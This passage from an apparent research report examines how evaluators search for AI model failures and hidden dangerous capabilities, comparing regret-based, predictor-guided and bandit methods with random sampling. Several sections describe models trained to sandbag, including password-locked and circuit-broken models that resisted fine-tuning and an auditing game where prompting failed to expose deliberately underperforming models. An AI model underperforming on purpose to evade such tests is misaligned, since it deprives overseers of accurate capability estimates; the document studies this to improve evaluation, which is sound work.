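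Regret(π_MMR, θ) ≤ min_π' max_θ' Regret(π', θ')

The right-hand side is the lowest worst-case regret that any policy can achieve. Jiang and colleagues proved in 2021 that Prioritised Level Replay has the same property at equilibrium if it ranks scenarios by true regret and the agent learns only from replays. This result carries over to ACCEL.

An example from Dennis and colleagues shows what the guarantee adds to good average performance. There are five scenarios, and a score of 75 or more counts as success. One policy scores 75 on all of them. Five other policies each score 100 on four scenarios and 0 on the fifth, with each policy failing a different scenario. Training for the highest average selects one of these five, which averages 80 but fails one scenario completely. Minimax regret selects the first policy, because its worst-case regret is 25 and the others' is 100. More generally,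 if scores for success and failure are far enough apart and some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, a minimax-regret policy also succeeds in all those scenarios.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) applies regret-based training to a safety problem. A simulated mouse learns to find cheese that is nearly always in the top-left corner. A mouse that always runs to the corner gets almost the best possible average reward, so training on random mazes may never correct it. A regret-maximising teacher would put the cheese somewhere else. The paper proves that, if the agent can see the whole scenario, a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum has an expected return within ε of the best possible on any mix of scenarios in the space. In experiments, regret-based methods produced fewer corner-seeking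 mice than random training did, but still produced some.

Even for training, the guarantee is limited. Monette and colleagues point out that the earlier results apply only if training reaches equilibrium, which is unlikely when the agent and the teacher are both neural networks. They prove that a modified method converges, but only to a local solution, and in practice they drop some of the proof's assumptions because the method works better without them.

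The bound can also be too loose to be useful. In the example from Beukman and colleagues, the two T-shaped mazes keep the worst-case regret at 1 whatever the agent does. The space also contains ordinary mazes with a reward of at most 0.9. An agent that solves none of these has a regret of at most 0.9 on each, which is within the bound. The teacher keeps choosing the T-shaped mazes, so the agent gets no practice on the others.

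### A fixed model

The guarantee bounds a policy's worst-case regret only once training has minimized that regret. An evaluator tests one model without training it, so the guarantee doesn't apply, and the model's worst-case regret, max_θ Regret(π, θ), can be any size.

The evaluator still has to find the scenarios where regret is highest, which is the teacher's job, and the theorem doesn't help with that. At equilibrium, the teacher is by definition already choosing those scenarios, so the proof assumes that the search has succeeded. The theorem doesn't limit how many trials the search could take. Unlike a random sample, a regret-guided search that finds no failures doesn't by itself bound the failure rate. The theorem also doesn't guarantee variety, since a teacher at equilibrium may use only a few scenarios.

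Results from training are also weak evidence of how well regret finds the failures of a fixed policy, because a method can produce better agents without measuring regret accurately. Mead and colleagues note that positive value loss has worked well in training even though it rewards scenarios where the agent does better than expected, which is roughly the reverse of what a regret measure should reward. Testing how well regret finds failures requires experiments in which the policy stays fixed during the search.

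### Regret in bandit theory

Regret has a second meaning, used for multi-armed bandits, which are models of repeated choice among options with unknown average payoffs, like a row of slot machines. This meaning also comes up in work on adaptive testing, so the two could easily be confused. If the best option pays μ* on average, the cumulative regret after n choices is nμ* minus the expected total payoff of the choices actually made. Dennis and colleagues trace both meanings to the decision theorist Leonard Savage, who proposed minimax regret in 1951.

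In testing, cumulative regret would describe the evaluator's choices, not the model's performance. In the earlier invented case, trials in a risky group of scenarios produce a failure 5% of the time and all other trials produce none. If the payoff is the number of failures found, running 200 trials in the risky group has an expected payoff of 10. Splitting them equally between the two groups has an expected payoff of 5, so its cumulative regret is also 5. An evaluator wants cumulative regret to be low, whereas a regret-based search looks for scenarios where the tested model's regret is high.

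## What should regret measure when the capability itself is the danger?

In training, high regret marks a scenario that the agent should have solved but didn't, which makes it useful practice. An evaluator who used the same definition in a capability test would select scenarios where the model fails and miss those where it shows the dangerous capability. For example, if an ideal attacker could break into every network in a test set, regret would be highest on the networks that the tested model never breaks into and close to zero on those it nearly always breaks into.

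One fix is to compare the model with itself under stronger elicitation, which gives elicitation regret. Another is to compare its conduct with a safe agent's, which gives safety regret. The evaluator can also drop the comparison and use the probability of failure. Elicitation regret belongs in capability tests, because eliciting misbehaviour would invalidate a propensity test. Safety regret is more useful for propensity, and failure probability works for both.

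### Elicitation regret

Let p_0(θ) be the model's success rate on scenario θ in ordinary trials, and p_e(θ) its success rate under elicitation method e, such as a better prompt or fine-tuning. Elicitation regret is

max_e p_e(θ) - p_0(θ)

The best achievable score here is the highest that this particular model can reach, rather than the highest possible for any policy. Elicitation regret can't be negative if the ordinary set-up counts as one of the methods.

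In an invented example, a perfect attacker would complete all three of these scenarios every time.

| Scenario | Ordinary success | Best elicited success | Elicitation regret | Regret against a perfect attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Regret against the perfect attacker is highest on C, the one scenario where the model poses no threat. Elicitation regret is highest on B, where an ordinary test would badly underestimate the model. But elicitation regret is zero on both A and C, even though the model completes A nine times out of ten with no special help. An evaluator who followed elicitation regret alone would have no reason to look at A. Elicitation regret can therefore help find hidden capability, but it can't replace a search for scenarios where the model succeeds.

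To measure elicitation regret on B, the evaluator has to run elicited trials there, and those trials already show that the model can succeed 80% of the time. Subtracting the ordinary 10% success rate adds nothing to the evidence of danger.

The difference is more useful for judging how far to trust ordinary results on other scenarios. Suppose an evaluator has run ordinary trials on 500 scenarios and can run elicited trials on only 30 of them, drawn at random. If elicitation regret is near zero on all 30, the ordinary results are probably a fair guide to the model's capability on most of the rest. If it is 0.7 on several of them, low ordinary scores on the other 470 are weak evidence that the model lacks the capability.

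### Safety regret

Safety regret is the expected score of a safe reference minus the model's expected score, where the score penalises harm. In another invented example, an agent looks after a company's server. It earns 1 point for finishing its job and loses 10 points if it destroys data that someone needs.

In the first scenario, the disk is full and the agent has to make room. The tested model always succeeds, but in 20% of trials it deletes the only backup to do so, which makes its expected score 1 - 10 × 0.2 = -1. A careful reference always makes room by deleting temporary files and scores 1.

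In the second scenario, the task is to save one of two customer databases from a failing disk, and there is time to copy only one. The model and the reference both save one database and lose the other, so both score 1 - 10 = -9.

| Scenario | Probability of harm | Model's score | Reference's score | Safety regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full disk (harm avoidable) | 0.2 | -1 | 1 | 2 |
| Failing disk (harm unavoidable) | 1 | -9 | -9 | 0 |

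Safety regret is highest for the full disk, the scenario where the developer can improve the model. The failing disk has the highest probability of harm, although no agent could have done better there. The company still needs to know about the failing disk, because it may decide not to run a server this way at all.

If the penalty for unsafe actions is too small, a search for them will favor scenarios where the model is merely incompetent. For example, if the agent loses only 2 for destroying data, safety regret in the full-disk scenario falls to 0.4. That scenario would then rank below one where the model harmlessly fails to finish its job half the time, which has a regret of 0.5.

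Safety regret adds little to failure probability when requests are plainly criminal. A safe reference refuses and scores zero. If completing the request carries no reward, the model's safety regret is the penalty times the probability that it helps, which ranks scenarios exactly as failure probability does. The two rankings can differ when completing the request has some value of its own or when some harm is unavoidable.

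### Plain failure probability

In a dangerous-capability test, where the model's success is the bad outcome, the relevant probability is the success rate under the best available elicitation, max_e p_e(θ). This rate isn't regret, because nothing is subtracted from it. In the first example, ranking by this rate puts A first at 0.9, B second at 0.8 and C last, which is a sensible order for an evaluator who needs one demonstration of the capability.

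It is also closer to how evaluators define thresholds. Irregular's examples of possible thresholds include finding a set number of vulnerabilities from a list and reaching a level of capability clearly above what attackers already have. Both depend on what the model can achieve, regardless of how much of it an ordinary test would have shown.

Elicitation also reduces the number of trials this search needs. Two elicited trials on B have a 96% chance of producing at least one success, compared with 19% for two ordinary trials. But if no trial has succeeded yet, all scenarios tie at zero, and the evaluator needs partial credit, such as the milestones in AISI's The Last Ones, to see where the model came closest.

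### Choosing a reference

**Best of k attempts.** This reference is the model itself, scored by the best of k attempts. It needs no new equipment, but it takes k trials per scenario. Ten attempts at the price of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy would cost about $1,700. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the regret estimate is

1 - (1-p)^k - p

For k = 2 this simplifies to p(1-p), which is learnability. For k = 10 it peaks at about 0.70, when the model succeeds on 23% of attempts. The estimate is zero whenever p is zero, so it misses any capability that the model hides on every attempt. It can also be well above zero for a model that is unreliable but hides nothing, like the bug-fixing agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested.

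Another model can serve as the reference for measuring regret. It needs its own trials but no training. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) used 51 references to look for weaknesses in a football-playing policy: 48 earlier versions of the policy and three built-in bots. No reference can have a higher expected score than the best possible policy, so a reference's expected score minus the tested policy's is a lower bound on true regret. Using several references helps because each may do well in different scenarios.

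The same reasoning works for safety regret, since any reference that behaves better shows that better behaviour was possible. It doesn't work for elicitation regret, which should be measured against the best the tested model itself can do. If the reference is a stronger model that always completes C, C gets a regret of 1 even though the tested model can't do C under any elicitation. A weaker reference can make regret too low to reveal abilities the tested model is hiding.

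As a stand-in for the model's hidden ability, a human expert's score is too high on tasks that only the human can do and too low on tasks where the model is better. AISI estimates that one attempt at the range The Last Ones would take an expert 20 hours, which would cost $2,000 at an assumed $100 an hour, and an expert who has solved the range can't attempt it afresh. An expert's solution does prove that a scenario is solvable, so the evaluator can tell a hard test from a broken one.

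Making **a fine-tuned copy** requires access to the model's weights or to a training service, and usually some correct demonstrations. For a cyber range, a demonstration would be a complete successful attack. The copy's score overestimates the model's hidden capability if fine-tuning taught the copy something new, and underestimates it if the copy still performs below its ability.

### Experiments on hidden capability

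A test can underestimate a model that isn't hiding anything, as AISI's test did with GPT-5.5 under the token cap. When a model deliberately hides a capability, an evaluator doesn't normally know how much it is hiding. Researchers get around this by training password-locked models, which do badly unless the prompt contains a password. The gap between the scores with and without the password shows how much is hidden, and a good elicitation method should close that gap without using the password.

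*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for recovering hidden capability in models of this kind. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning could recover it, but steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations, failed. On code generation, only fine-tuning worked.

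Le and colleagues tested eleven password-locked models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on multiple-choice science questions. Fine-tuning closed 90% to 103% of the gap on average, depending on the model. Adding random noise to the weights, another proposed method, closed at most 3%.

Fine-tuning did far worse on a model that had also gone through circuit breaking, a further round of training that makes hidden capability harder to elicit. It closed at most 19% of the gap, but with the password the model still scored within four percentage points of its original level. An evaluator without the password would have measured a small elicitation regret on a model that had kept nearly all of its capability.

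*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) reports quite different results with the Mistral models from *The Elicitation Game*. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly without the password. "Base" and "instruct" are two versions of the underlying model, and "prefill" means starting the model's reply with a phrase that commits it to giving the correct answer.

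| Method | Locked, base | Locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 57 | 50 | 61 | 25 |
| Five examples in the prompt | 58 | 51 | 27 | 28 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28 | 18 | 58 | 29 |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on (LoRA) | 39 | 21 | 55 | 34 |
| Retraining selected attention heads | 52 | 52 | 57 | 39 |

On the password-locked models, simple prompting beat both ordinary kinds of fine-tuning, which also varied widely between runs. One possible reason is that Niyigaba and colleagues took their training examples from a general-knowledge benchmark, while the knowledge hidden in *The Elicitation Game*'s models is hazardous. No method came first in every column. An evaluator who had relied on fine-tuning all the weights would have underestimated the locked models by at least 30 percentage points, which is a good reason to use the highest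 result from several methods.

Elicitation can also lower a model's accuracy. In a separate test, Niyigaba and colleagues instructed models to answer wrongly and then put five correct examples in the prompt. On general-knowledge questions, the examples raised one model's accuracy by 46 percentage points and lowered another's by 9.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic, describes a harder problem. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose, and a second team had to work out which two. Oak underperformed only on hacking exercises, and Cedar on many kinds of task.

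Prompting misled the second team, because Cedar improved less than some honest models did when given worked examples and sixteen other prompts, including Bible verses. Training on a single correct demonstration of a task, produced by a stronger model, recovered all of the hidden capability on that task. The team ran out of time to train Oak on the hacking exercises during the game, so it found this result for Oak only in a later analysis.

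The same training also raised some scores by more than the models had been hiding. Oak gained about 35 percentage points on the hacking exercises, while the password raised its score by only 13. One honest model gained 10 points on graduate-level science questions. Part of these gains may be luck, because Taylor and colleagues trained each model many times on the same demonstration and kept whichever version scored best on the evaluation. Some of the training also taught models the answer. Most models rose to nearly 100% at tic-tac-toe because the opponent always played the same way and they could copy the winning moves.

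Using a fine-tuned copy would therefore put Oak's elicitation regret at about 0.35, nearly three times the gap that the password revealed. That overstates what Oak was hiding, but it may still be a fair measure of the danger if attackers can fine-tune the model, because they would gain the extra 22 points too.

The honest models' gains also mean that high elicitation regret doesn't prove that a model is underperforming on purpose. Even with training allowed, the second team misjudged three of the five models. Taylor and colleagues conclude that underperformance may be easier to remove than to detect. Removing it is enough to decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

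However, training on a task other than the one being tested can fail. A science demonstration raised Cedar's hacking score by 17 points, but demonstrations of other tasks had almost no effect on Oak's. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests didn't help either one. This is a problem for evaluations of open-ended work, such as research, where Taylor and colleagues think good demonstrations may be impossible to produce.

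Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score the results, but *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) found that it failed to recover the capability of some models trained to hold back. Supervised training on correct examples did recover it.

The models in all these experiments underperformed because researchers had trained or told them to. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model that holds back without being trained or told to might be harder to elicit. An evaluator who sees no success on scenario C under any method should therefore check that the methods work. One way is to password-lock a copy of the model on a similar task that it can do, then measure how much of the lost performance the methods recover. If they recover little, the zero on C is weak evidence that the model lacks the capability. Even if they recover all of it, the check covers only the kind of underperformance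 that the evaluator trained into the copy.

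## Has regret-based search found failures that random sampling missed?

The closest thing to a direct test is a study in simulated football, in which Samvelyan and colleagues searched for weaknesses in TiZero. This policy controls a team's ten outfield players and had trained for 45 days on a large computing cluster. It stayed fixed during the search. The search reached higher estimated regret than random sampling and found mistakes as basic as own goals. It is less clear whether random sampling would have missed those mistakes, because the comparison covered average regret and scoring rates, not which failures each method found.

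### How MADRID searches

In the MADRID method, a scenario is the starting coordinates of the ball and the 20 outfield players. Play stops at the first goal or after 128 steps, compared with 3,000 steps in a full match. A team gets 1 for scoring, -1 for conceding and 0 if neither team scores.

MADRID estimates regret by comparing two matchups from each starting position. One of the 51 reference policies plays against TiZero, and then TiZero takes the reference policy's side and plays against a copy of itself. The estimate is the reference policy's result minus TiZero's, averaged over four repetitions, so it lies between -2 and 2.

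MADRID stores the best scenarios in an archive. It divides the field into 160 cells by the position of the ball, and each reference has its own set of cells, which makes 8,160 places in all. After putting random scenarios in some of them, it repeats four steps:

1. Pick a stored scenario, along with the reference it belongs to.
2. Shift the players and the ball by small random amounts.
3. Estimate regret on the new scenario with the same reference.
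4. Find the cell that matches the new ball position, and store the scenario there if the cell is empty or holds one with a lower estimate.

For example, suppose the reference scores in three of its four trials on a new scenario and the fourth ends without a goal, for an average of 0.75. TiZero scores in one trial, concedes in another, and the other two end without a goal, for an average of 0. The regret estimate is the difference, 0.75, so the new scenario replaces a stored one with an estimate of 0.5.

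The archive stores the highest-regret scenario found for each part of the field, which keeps the search from settling on a few scenarios with very high regret. The stored scenarios have different ball positions, but many of them can expose the same weakness.

### Two random baselines

Samvelyan and colleagues compared MADRID with two simpler methods.

| Method | Where new scenarios come from | Keeps the best in each cell | Average estimated regret |
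|---|---|---|---|
| Random baseline | Drawn at random | No | Slightly below 0 |
| Targeted baseline | Drawn at random | Yes | Close to MADRID's at first, then lower |
| MADRID | Changes to stored scenarios | Yes | Highest |

The random baseline's average regret was slightly below zero because TiZero is better than every reference on random starting positions. But that average covers unselected scenarios, while MADRID's covers only the highest-regret scenario found in each cell. An average near zero can occur even when there are many failures. For example, if a reference did one goal better than TiZero on 10% of random scenarios, one goal worse on 12%, and the same on the rest, average regret would be -0.02 even though one scenario in ten exposed a weakness.

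The targeted baseline is a fairer comparison. It draws all its scenarios at random and uses regret only to decide which ones to keep. An evaluator could do the same with any random sample, as long as a reference also ran the scenarios. The targeted baseline performed about as well as MADRID in the early iterations but then fell behind. Samvelyan and colleagues attribute this to the baseline not building on the high-regret scenarios it had already found.

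So changing stored scenarios helped, but only after the search had run for a while. A full run had 5,000 iterations and took about 8.5 days. With at least one new scenario per iteration and eight trials per scenario, that is at least 40,000 trials. At $168 each, the price for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, 40,000 trials would cost $6.7 million. An evaluator with 300 trials could test only 37 scenarios at eight trials each, too few to fill the 160 cells for even one reference. With so few scenarios, the football results give little reason to prefer MADRID to random sampling with an archive.

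The experiment also doesn't isolate the value of regret, because Samvelyan and colleagues didn't run the same search with a simpler score, such as how often TiZero concedes. The improvement over the targeted baseline might come from changing promising scenarios, whichever score is used to pick them.

### The failures it found

On the scenarios that MADRID found, the references scored against TiZero about 70% of the time. On about 90% of the scenarios, a nominally weaker reference did better than TiZero. Most of the other trials ended without a goal for either side. In his doctoral thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Samvelyan (2024) attributes this to randomness in the game.

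Samvelyan and colleagues then described eleven weaknesses they found in the highest-regret scenarios. TiZero often passed to teammates who were clearly offside, which gave away a free kick, while the reference ran straight for goal and scored. From other positions, TiZero shot into its own goal, but references starting from the same positions counterattacked. TiZero's players always sprint, and three of its defenders failed to stop an opponent who moved slowly past them with the ball. TiZero also shot from narrow angles when even the game's easiest built-in bot would have passed to a better-placed teammate. In one scenario, the player with the ball ran back and forth for no apparent reason.

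A developer could use these results directly, because each failure comes with a starting position that reproduces the situation and a reference that shows better play. But Samvelyan and colleagues don't describe inspecting the targeted baseline's best scenarios in the same way, so random sampling may also have found own goals and offside passes.

The search found more regret when it used later versions of TiZero as references than when it used earlier ones. The built-in bots exposed about as much regret as versions from the middle of TiZero's training. Because 48 of the 51 references are earlier versions of TiZero, they may share some of its weaknesses, which the search would miss.

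### Why 70% is not a failure rate

The 70% isn't an estimate of how often TiZero would concede in ordinary play. MADRID kept these scenarios because TiZero did badly on them, and it kept one per cell no matter how often such positions come up in matches. It also started from players placed at random on the field, so some of the positions may never come up in a match.

The figure may also be too high for the selected scenarios themselves. Four repetitions give a noisy estimate, and an archive that keeps the highest estimate in each cell will favour scenarios where the reference happened to do well. New trials on the stored scenarios would show how much of the estimated regret was due to chance, but neither the original paper nor Samvelyan's thesis chapter on MADRID reports any.

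Both methods keep the highest noisy estimates, so luck probably doesn't explain the whole gap between MADRID and the targeted baseline. It is also unlikely to explain all of the most extreme results. One scenario had an estimated regret of 1.75, which means that TiZero got the worst possible outcome in seven of the eight trials and the other ended without a goal. Still, checking the results with fresh trials would take little compute compared with the search.

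### A robot study that reports regret but doesn't search for it

A University of York study, *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026), might look like a second test. It compared three scenario generators using a simulated robot that has to visit numbered tiles around the wall of a circular room, in order, without hitting obstacles. Each generator produced 512 scenarios, and the robot ran each scenario 50 times, for 25,600 trials per generator.

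Two of the generators placed the tiles and obstacles at random. The third was a loop built around two language models, one of which wrote scenarios while the other criticised them. After the robot had run a revised scenario, a program decided whether to ask for variations on it or for something new. It asked for variations if the robot met any of three conditions:

- it succeeded in 45 or fewer of the 50 trials;
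- it crashed more than 24 times;
- it visited less than 75% of the tiles on average.

Hodge and colleagues' experiment tests a search guided by failures, since regret isn't among these conditions and they only reported it afterwards. They also define regret differently, as the robot's average path length divided by the shortest possible one, and it was similar for all three generators.

This ratio is a poor guide to failure. Hodge and colleagues point out that it measures how direct the robot's route was, not how hard the scenario was to complete. They also record a path length of zero when the robot visits a wrong tile. If those zeros go into the average, failing can make regret look better. Suppose the shortest route takes 500 steps, and the robot needs 600 in half its trials and visits a wrong tile in the other half. Its average path length is 300, which gives a ratio of 0.6, lower than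 the 1 a perfect robot would get.

The robot succeeded in roughly 80% of trials on the random scenarios. It succeeded less often and had more collisions on the scenarios from the language-model loop. The loop often arranged obstacles in arcs, T-junctions and blocking lines, which random placement would rarely produce.

But the loop could also make scenarios harder just by adding tiles and obstacles. It generally used 20 tiles and 10 obstacles, the most allowed, while the random generators drew anywhere from 1 to 20 tiles. Longer tasks in more crowded rooms are usually harder, so a random generator fixed at 20 tiles and 10 obstacles might have done just as well. Some of the loop's scenarios also exceeded the limit of ten obstacles.

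Hodge and colleagues were puzzled that the robot usually ended with a higher reward on the loop's scenarios, although it failed more of them. The larger number of tiles may also explain this. The robot earns a point for each correct tile, so a successful trial with 20 tiles earns far more than one with five.

The three lowest-reward scenarios that Hodge and colleagues describe all came from the loop. In the worst, a dense cluster of obstacles surrounded the robot's starting point. The robot ran out of time in 15 trials, visited a wrong tile in 7, and finished the other 28. The second-worst appears to be an earlier draft of the same layout, so the two count as one discovery. One of the random generators also produced a scenario with a very low reward. Hodge and colleagues see the approaches as complementary, since random generation provides coverage and the loop adds difficult cases.

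### No direct test in a dangerous-capability evaluation

A search of research preprints found no direct comparison of regret-based and random selection in a dangerous-capability evaluation. AI companies and government institutes may have made such comparisons without publishing them.

Some related work uses regret to choose training data rather than test scenarios. *Not All Errors Are Made Equal* (2024) fine-tuned a model that predicts how road users will move. It compared training on three sets from 76 recorded driving scenes, namely the 20 with the highest regret, the 20 with the lowest, and 20 chosen at random. Training on the high-regret scenes improved the collision measures by more than one standard deviation over either alternative. But picking those scenes required a regret score for all 76, so the result doesn't show that regret can find failures in fewer trials. *Scenario-Based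 Curriculum Generation for Multi-Agent Autonomous Driving* (2024) uses the maximum Monte Carlo estimate to choose driving scenarios for training a policy.

*Evaluating More with Less* (2026) is closer to the tests that evaluators run, because it compares ways of choosing test cases for AI agents. Its comparison with random sampling measures how accurately a fifth of the tests predicts an agent's overall success rate, not how well each method finds rare failures. A strategy that used a language model as a judge predicted this rate less accurately than random sampling did in all ten benchmark settings.

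Samvelyan's thesis also extends the football method to language models. The extended method, Rainbow Teaming, still keeps an archive, but sorts it by type of risk and style of attack instead of by field position. It searches directly for prompts that draw unsafe responses and doesn't use regret, which would measure how much better a reference would have done.

Regret in the football experiment is also closer to safety regret than to elicitation regret, because it is high where TiZero plays worse than another policy could. MADRID estimates regret separately for each new scenario, so an evaluator who used it to look for hidden capability would have to run elicited trials on every scenario.

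## How do other adaptive methods compare with random sampling?

Several adaptive methods look for failures directly, without using regret or a reference policy. They choose scenarios based on earlier results or on a prediction of where the model will fail. The evidence for these methods is stronger than the evidence for regret-based selection, because researchers have compared them with random sampling by counting the failures found or the trials needed.

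### DeepMind's failure search

The earliest of these comparisons, from 2018, also has the largest effect. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind tested five simulated drivers and five versions of the standing humanoid. Scenarios differed in the shape of the track for the drivers and in the starting position of the joints for the humanoid. A driver failed if it crashed into a wall, and the humanoid failed if it fell.

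They trained a neural network to estimate, from the scenario alone, how likely the agent is to fail. This failure predictor learned mostly from weaker versions of the same agent, which fail more often. The search then repeats three steps until the agent fails:

1. Draw a batch of random scenarios from the ordinary distribution.
2. Compute the predicted failure probability of each one, which takes almost no time.
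3. Run the agent on the scenario with the highest prediction.

Repeatedly running the single most failure-prone scenario would be the fastest search if the predictor were perfect, but a real predictor may be wrong about its top choice, and the search could then run forever. Drawing a new batch of scenarios for every trial avoids this.

In the invented case from earlier, 2% of scenarios fail 5% of the time and the rest never fail, so random sampling needs 1,000 trials on average to produce a failure. A batch of 10 contains at least one risky scenario 18% of the time, so a search whose predictor always ranks risky scenarios above safe ones needs about 109 trials. A batch of 100 contains one 87% of the time, which cuts the average to 23 trials, close to the minimum of 20. If the ranking is random, the search is no better than random sampling. If the predictor ranks risky scenarios below safe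 ones, larger batches make the search worse, and with batches of 100 it would practically never find a failure.

The table gives the average number of trials before the first failure. Each entry is the median across the five agents, with the lowest and highest values in brackets.

| | Random sampling | Failures from training first | Failure predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 (200 to 2,700) | no gain | 5 (3 to 11) |
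| Humanoid | 110,000 (60,000 to 180,000) | 10,000 (9,000 to 220,000) | 33 (19 to 56) |

The middle column shows a simpler method that needs no predictor. It reruns the scenarios on which the agent failed during training, most recent first, and switches to random sampling when they run out. For most of the humanoids it was much faster than random sampling. But one humanoid had learned to handle every scenario it had once failed, so the reruns were wasted. The drivers had fewer than 20 old failures that belonged to the test distribution, and none of those produced a new crash. An evaluator who reruns an earlier model's failures on its successor could waste runs in the same way.

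The savings in time were smaller than the savings in trials because training the predictor also takes time. For the median driver, the search took 1.1 minutes plus 5 minutes of training, compared with 2.7 hours for random sampling, a 27-fold improvement. For the humanoid, the improvement was 61-fold. Training time would matter less for a language-model agent whose trials last many hours.

Two features of the set-up helped. First, generating a thousand tracks or joint positions on a computer takes almost no effort, whereas a cyber range takes effort to build. An evaluator could get a similar benefit only if the predictor worked from a description of the range, before anyone built it. Second, the search stopped at the first failure, so these figures don't show how quickly it would find several different kinds of failure.

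### Thompson sampling on airline-service tasks

An evaluator can learn during testing which scenarios cause failures, instead of training a predictor in advance. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, did this with 70 scenarios in which a language-model agent handles an airline customer's request, such as changing a flight. Before testing, they gave each scenario a fixed impact score. The score was 5 for tasks involving an irreversible action, 4 for booking changes that needed payment or confirmation, 3 for other changes and 1 for looking something up. The aim was to maximize the total impact score across failed trials.

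Their method adapts Thompson sampling, a rule for multi-armed bandits that dates from 1933. For each scenario i it keeps two counts,

a_i = 1 + failures so far, b_i = 1 + passes so far

Before each trial, the method draws a random value θ_i for each scenario from a Beta(a_i, b_i) distribution, which describes how plausible each possible failure probability is given that scenario's counts. It then runs the scenario with the highest I_i θ_i, where I_i is the impact score, and updates that scenario's counts.

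For an untested scenario with an impact of 5, θ averages 1/2, so the score averages 2.5. That average rises to 3.3 if the scenario fails its first trial and falls to 1.7 if it passes. A lookup task can never score above 1. The draws vary widely at first and less as results accumulate, so the method explores less over time.

The full version also uses 17 features of the task description, such as whether the task involves a payment. After every trial, it refits a logistic regression (a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes) to all results so far and predicts a failure probability p̂_i for every scenario, including those it hasn't run. The counts become

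a_i = 1 + 2p̂_i + failures, b_i = 1 + 2(1 - p̂_i) + passes

so the prediction carries as much weight as two trials.

Maji and Ghose Chowdhury replayed 824 trials they had already recorded of a GPT-4o agent, between 6 and 17 per scenario, instead of running new trials for each method. Each time a method picked a scenario, it received the next recorded result for that scenario. They repeated this 30 times with the results in a different order. The table shows the average total impact of the failures found.

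| Trials | Uniform allocation | Simple rule | Thompson sampling with task features | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 62.2 | 205.3 | 215.4 | 250 |
| 100 | 124.1 | 382.1 | 374.7 | 470 |
| 300 | 372.3 | 830.1 | 906.2 | 1,006 |
| 700 | 858.0 | 1,056.2 | 1,053.6 | 1,057 |

Uniform allocation goes through the scenarios in a shuffled order, and drawing them at random gave almost the same totals. The simple rule multiplies each scenario's impact by its observed failure rate and runs the scenario with the highest result, except in one trial in ten, when it picks a scenario at random. Untested scenarios are given a failure rate of 100%.

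At 50 trials, Thompson sampling found 3.5 times as much impact as uniform allocation. The simple rule came within 10 points of Thompson sampling, the equivalent of two serious failures, so most of the advantage didn't depend on Thompson sampling. Thompson sampling and the simple rule were statistically indistinguishable from 100 to 200 trials, and Thompson sampling was clearly ahead only at 300 and 500. The task features helped at 50 and 100 trials and made no detectable difference after that.

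The impact scores also account for much of the gap. The paper's cost figures imply that Thompson sampling found about 44 failures in its 50 trials and uniform allocation about 22, with average impacts of 4.9 and 2.9. An evaluator who weighted all failures equally would have seen a twofold gain.

The gap closes as the budget grows partly because the methods replay a fixed set of recorded trials. Once a method has used up the trials of the scenarios that fail, it has to run the others, and at 700 trials every method has used 85% of the data. In live testing, an evaluator could keep rerunning a scenario that fails.

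It isn't clear, though, why an evaluator would want to maximize total failures, since the tenth failure on the same scenario adds as much to the total as the first. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury acknowledge that more failures don't necessarily mean more varied ones. An evaluator looking for different failures would have to stop using a scenario after the first failure on it, and the experiment doesn't show how the methods would compare under that rule.

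Failures were also very common. The total impact was 1,057 and each failure had a weight of at most 5, so at least 212 of the 824 trials failed. The cost figures suggest about 350 did, or 42%. At that rate, random sampling usually finds its first failure within two or three trials, so an evaluator who needs only one failure gains little from an adaptive method. However, 24 of the 70 scenarios never failed. Uniform allocation used 34% of its first 50 trials on these scenarios, compared with 2.8% for Thompson sampling.

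### Guided selection and generation of questions

Like the 2018 study, *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly a search finds its first failure, but it tested language models. A failure was a wrong answer to a school maths problem or a multi-step reasoning question.

ProEval uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each question x a predicted failure score μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for how uncertain that prediction is. Questions with similar text get similar predictions, and results from other models supply the starting point. The search first discards questions that look safe, keeping those where

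μ(x) + βσ(x) ≥ λ

Here λ is the score that counts as a failure, and β sets how much a question's uncertainty counts in its favour. The method picks the most uncertain of the remaining questions, which favours unexplored parts of the question set.

The search can also generate new questions rather than only choose from a fixed set. It gives the most promising questions to a second language model as examples and tells it to work out what they have in common and write a harder one. In one variant, the search also assigns a topic to the new question so that the second model doesn't keep producing versions of the same problem.

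Huang and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, used Gemini 3 Pro to write the new questions, and averaged the results of ten runs of 100 questions each. Ranges in the table cover several variants of a method.

| | Reasoning: questions to first failure | Reasoning: failure rate | Maths: questions to first failure | Maths: failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set, guided | 3.0 to 4.0 | 46% to 48% | 4.0 | 28% to 30% |
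| Fixed set, random | 9.3 | 17% | 11.7 | 7% |
| Generated, guided | 2.0 to 4.7 | 26% to 40% | 3.3 to 7.7 | 21% to 31% |
| Generated, random | 3.7 to 4.3 | 20% to 30% | 17.3 to 27.3 | 5% to 7% |

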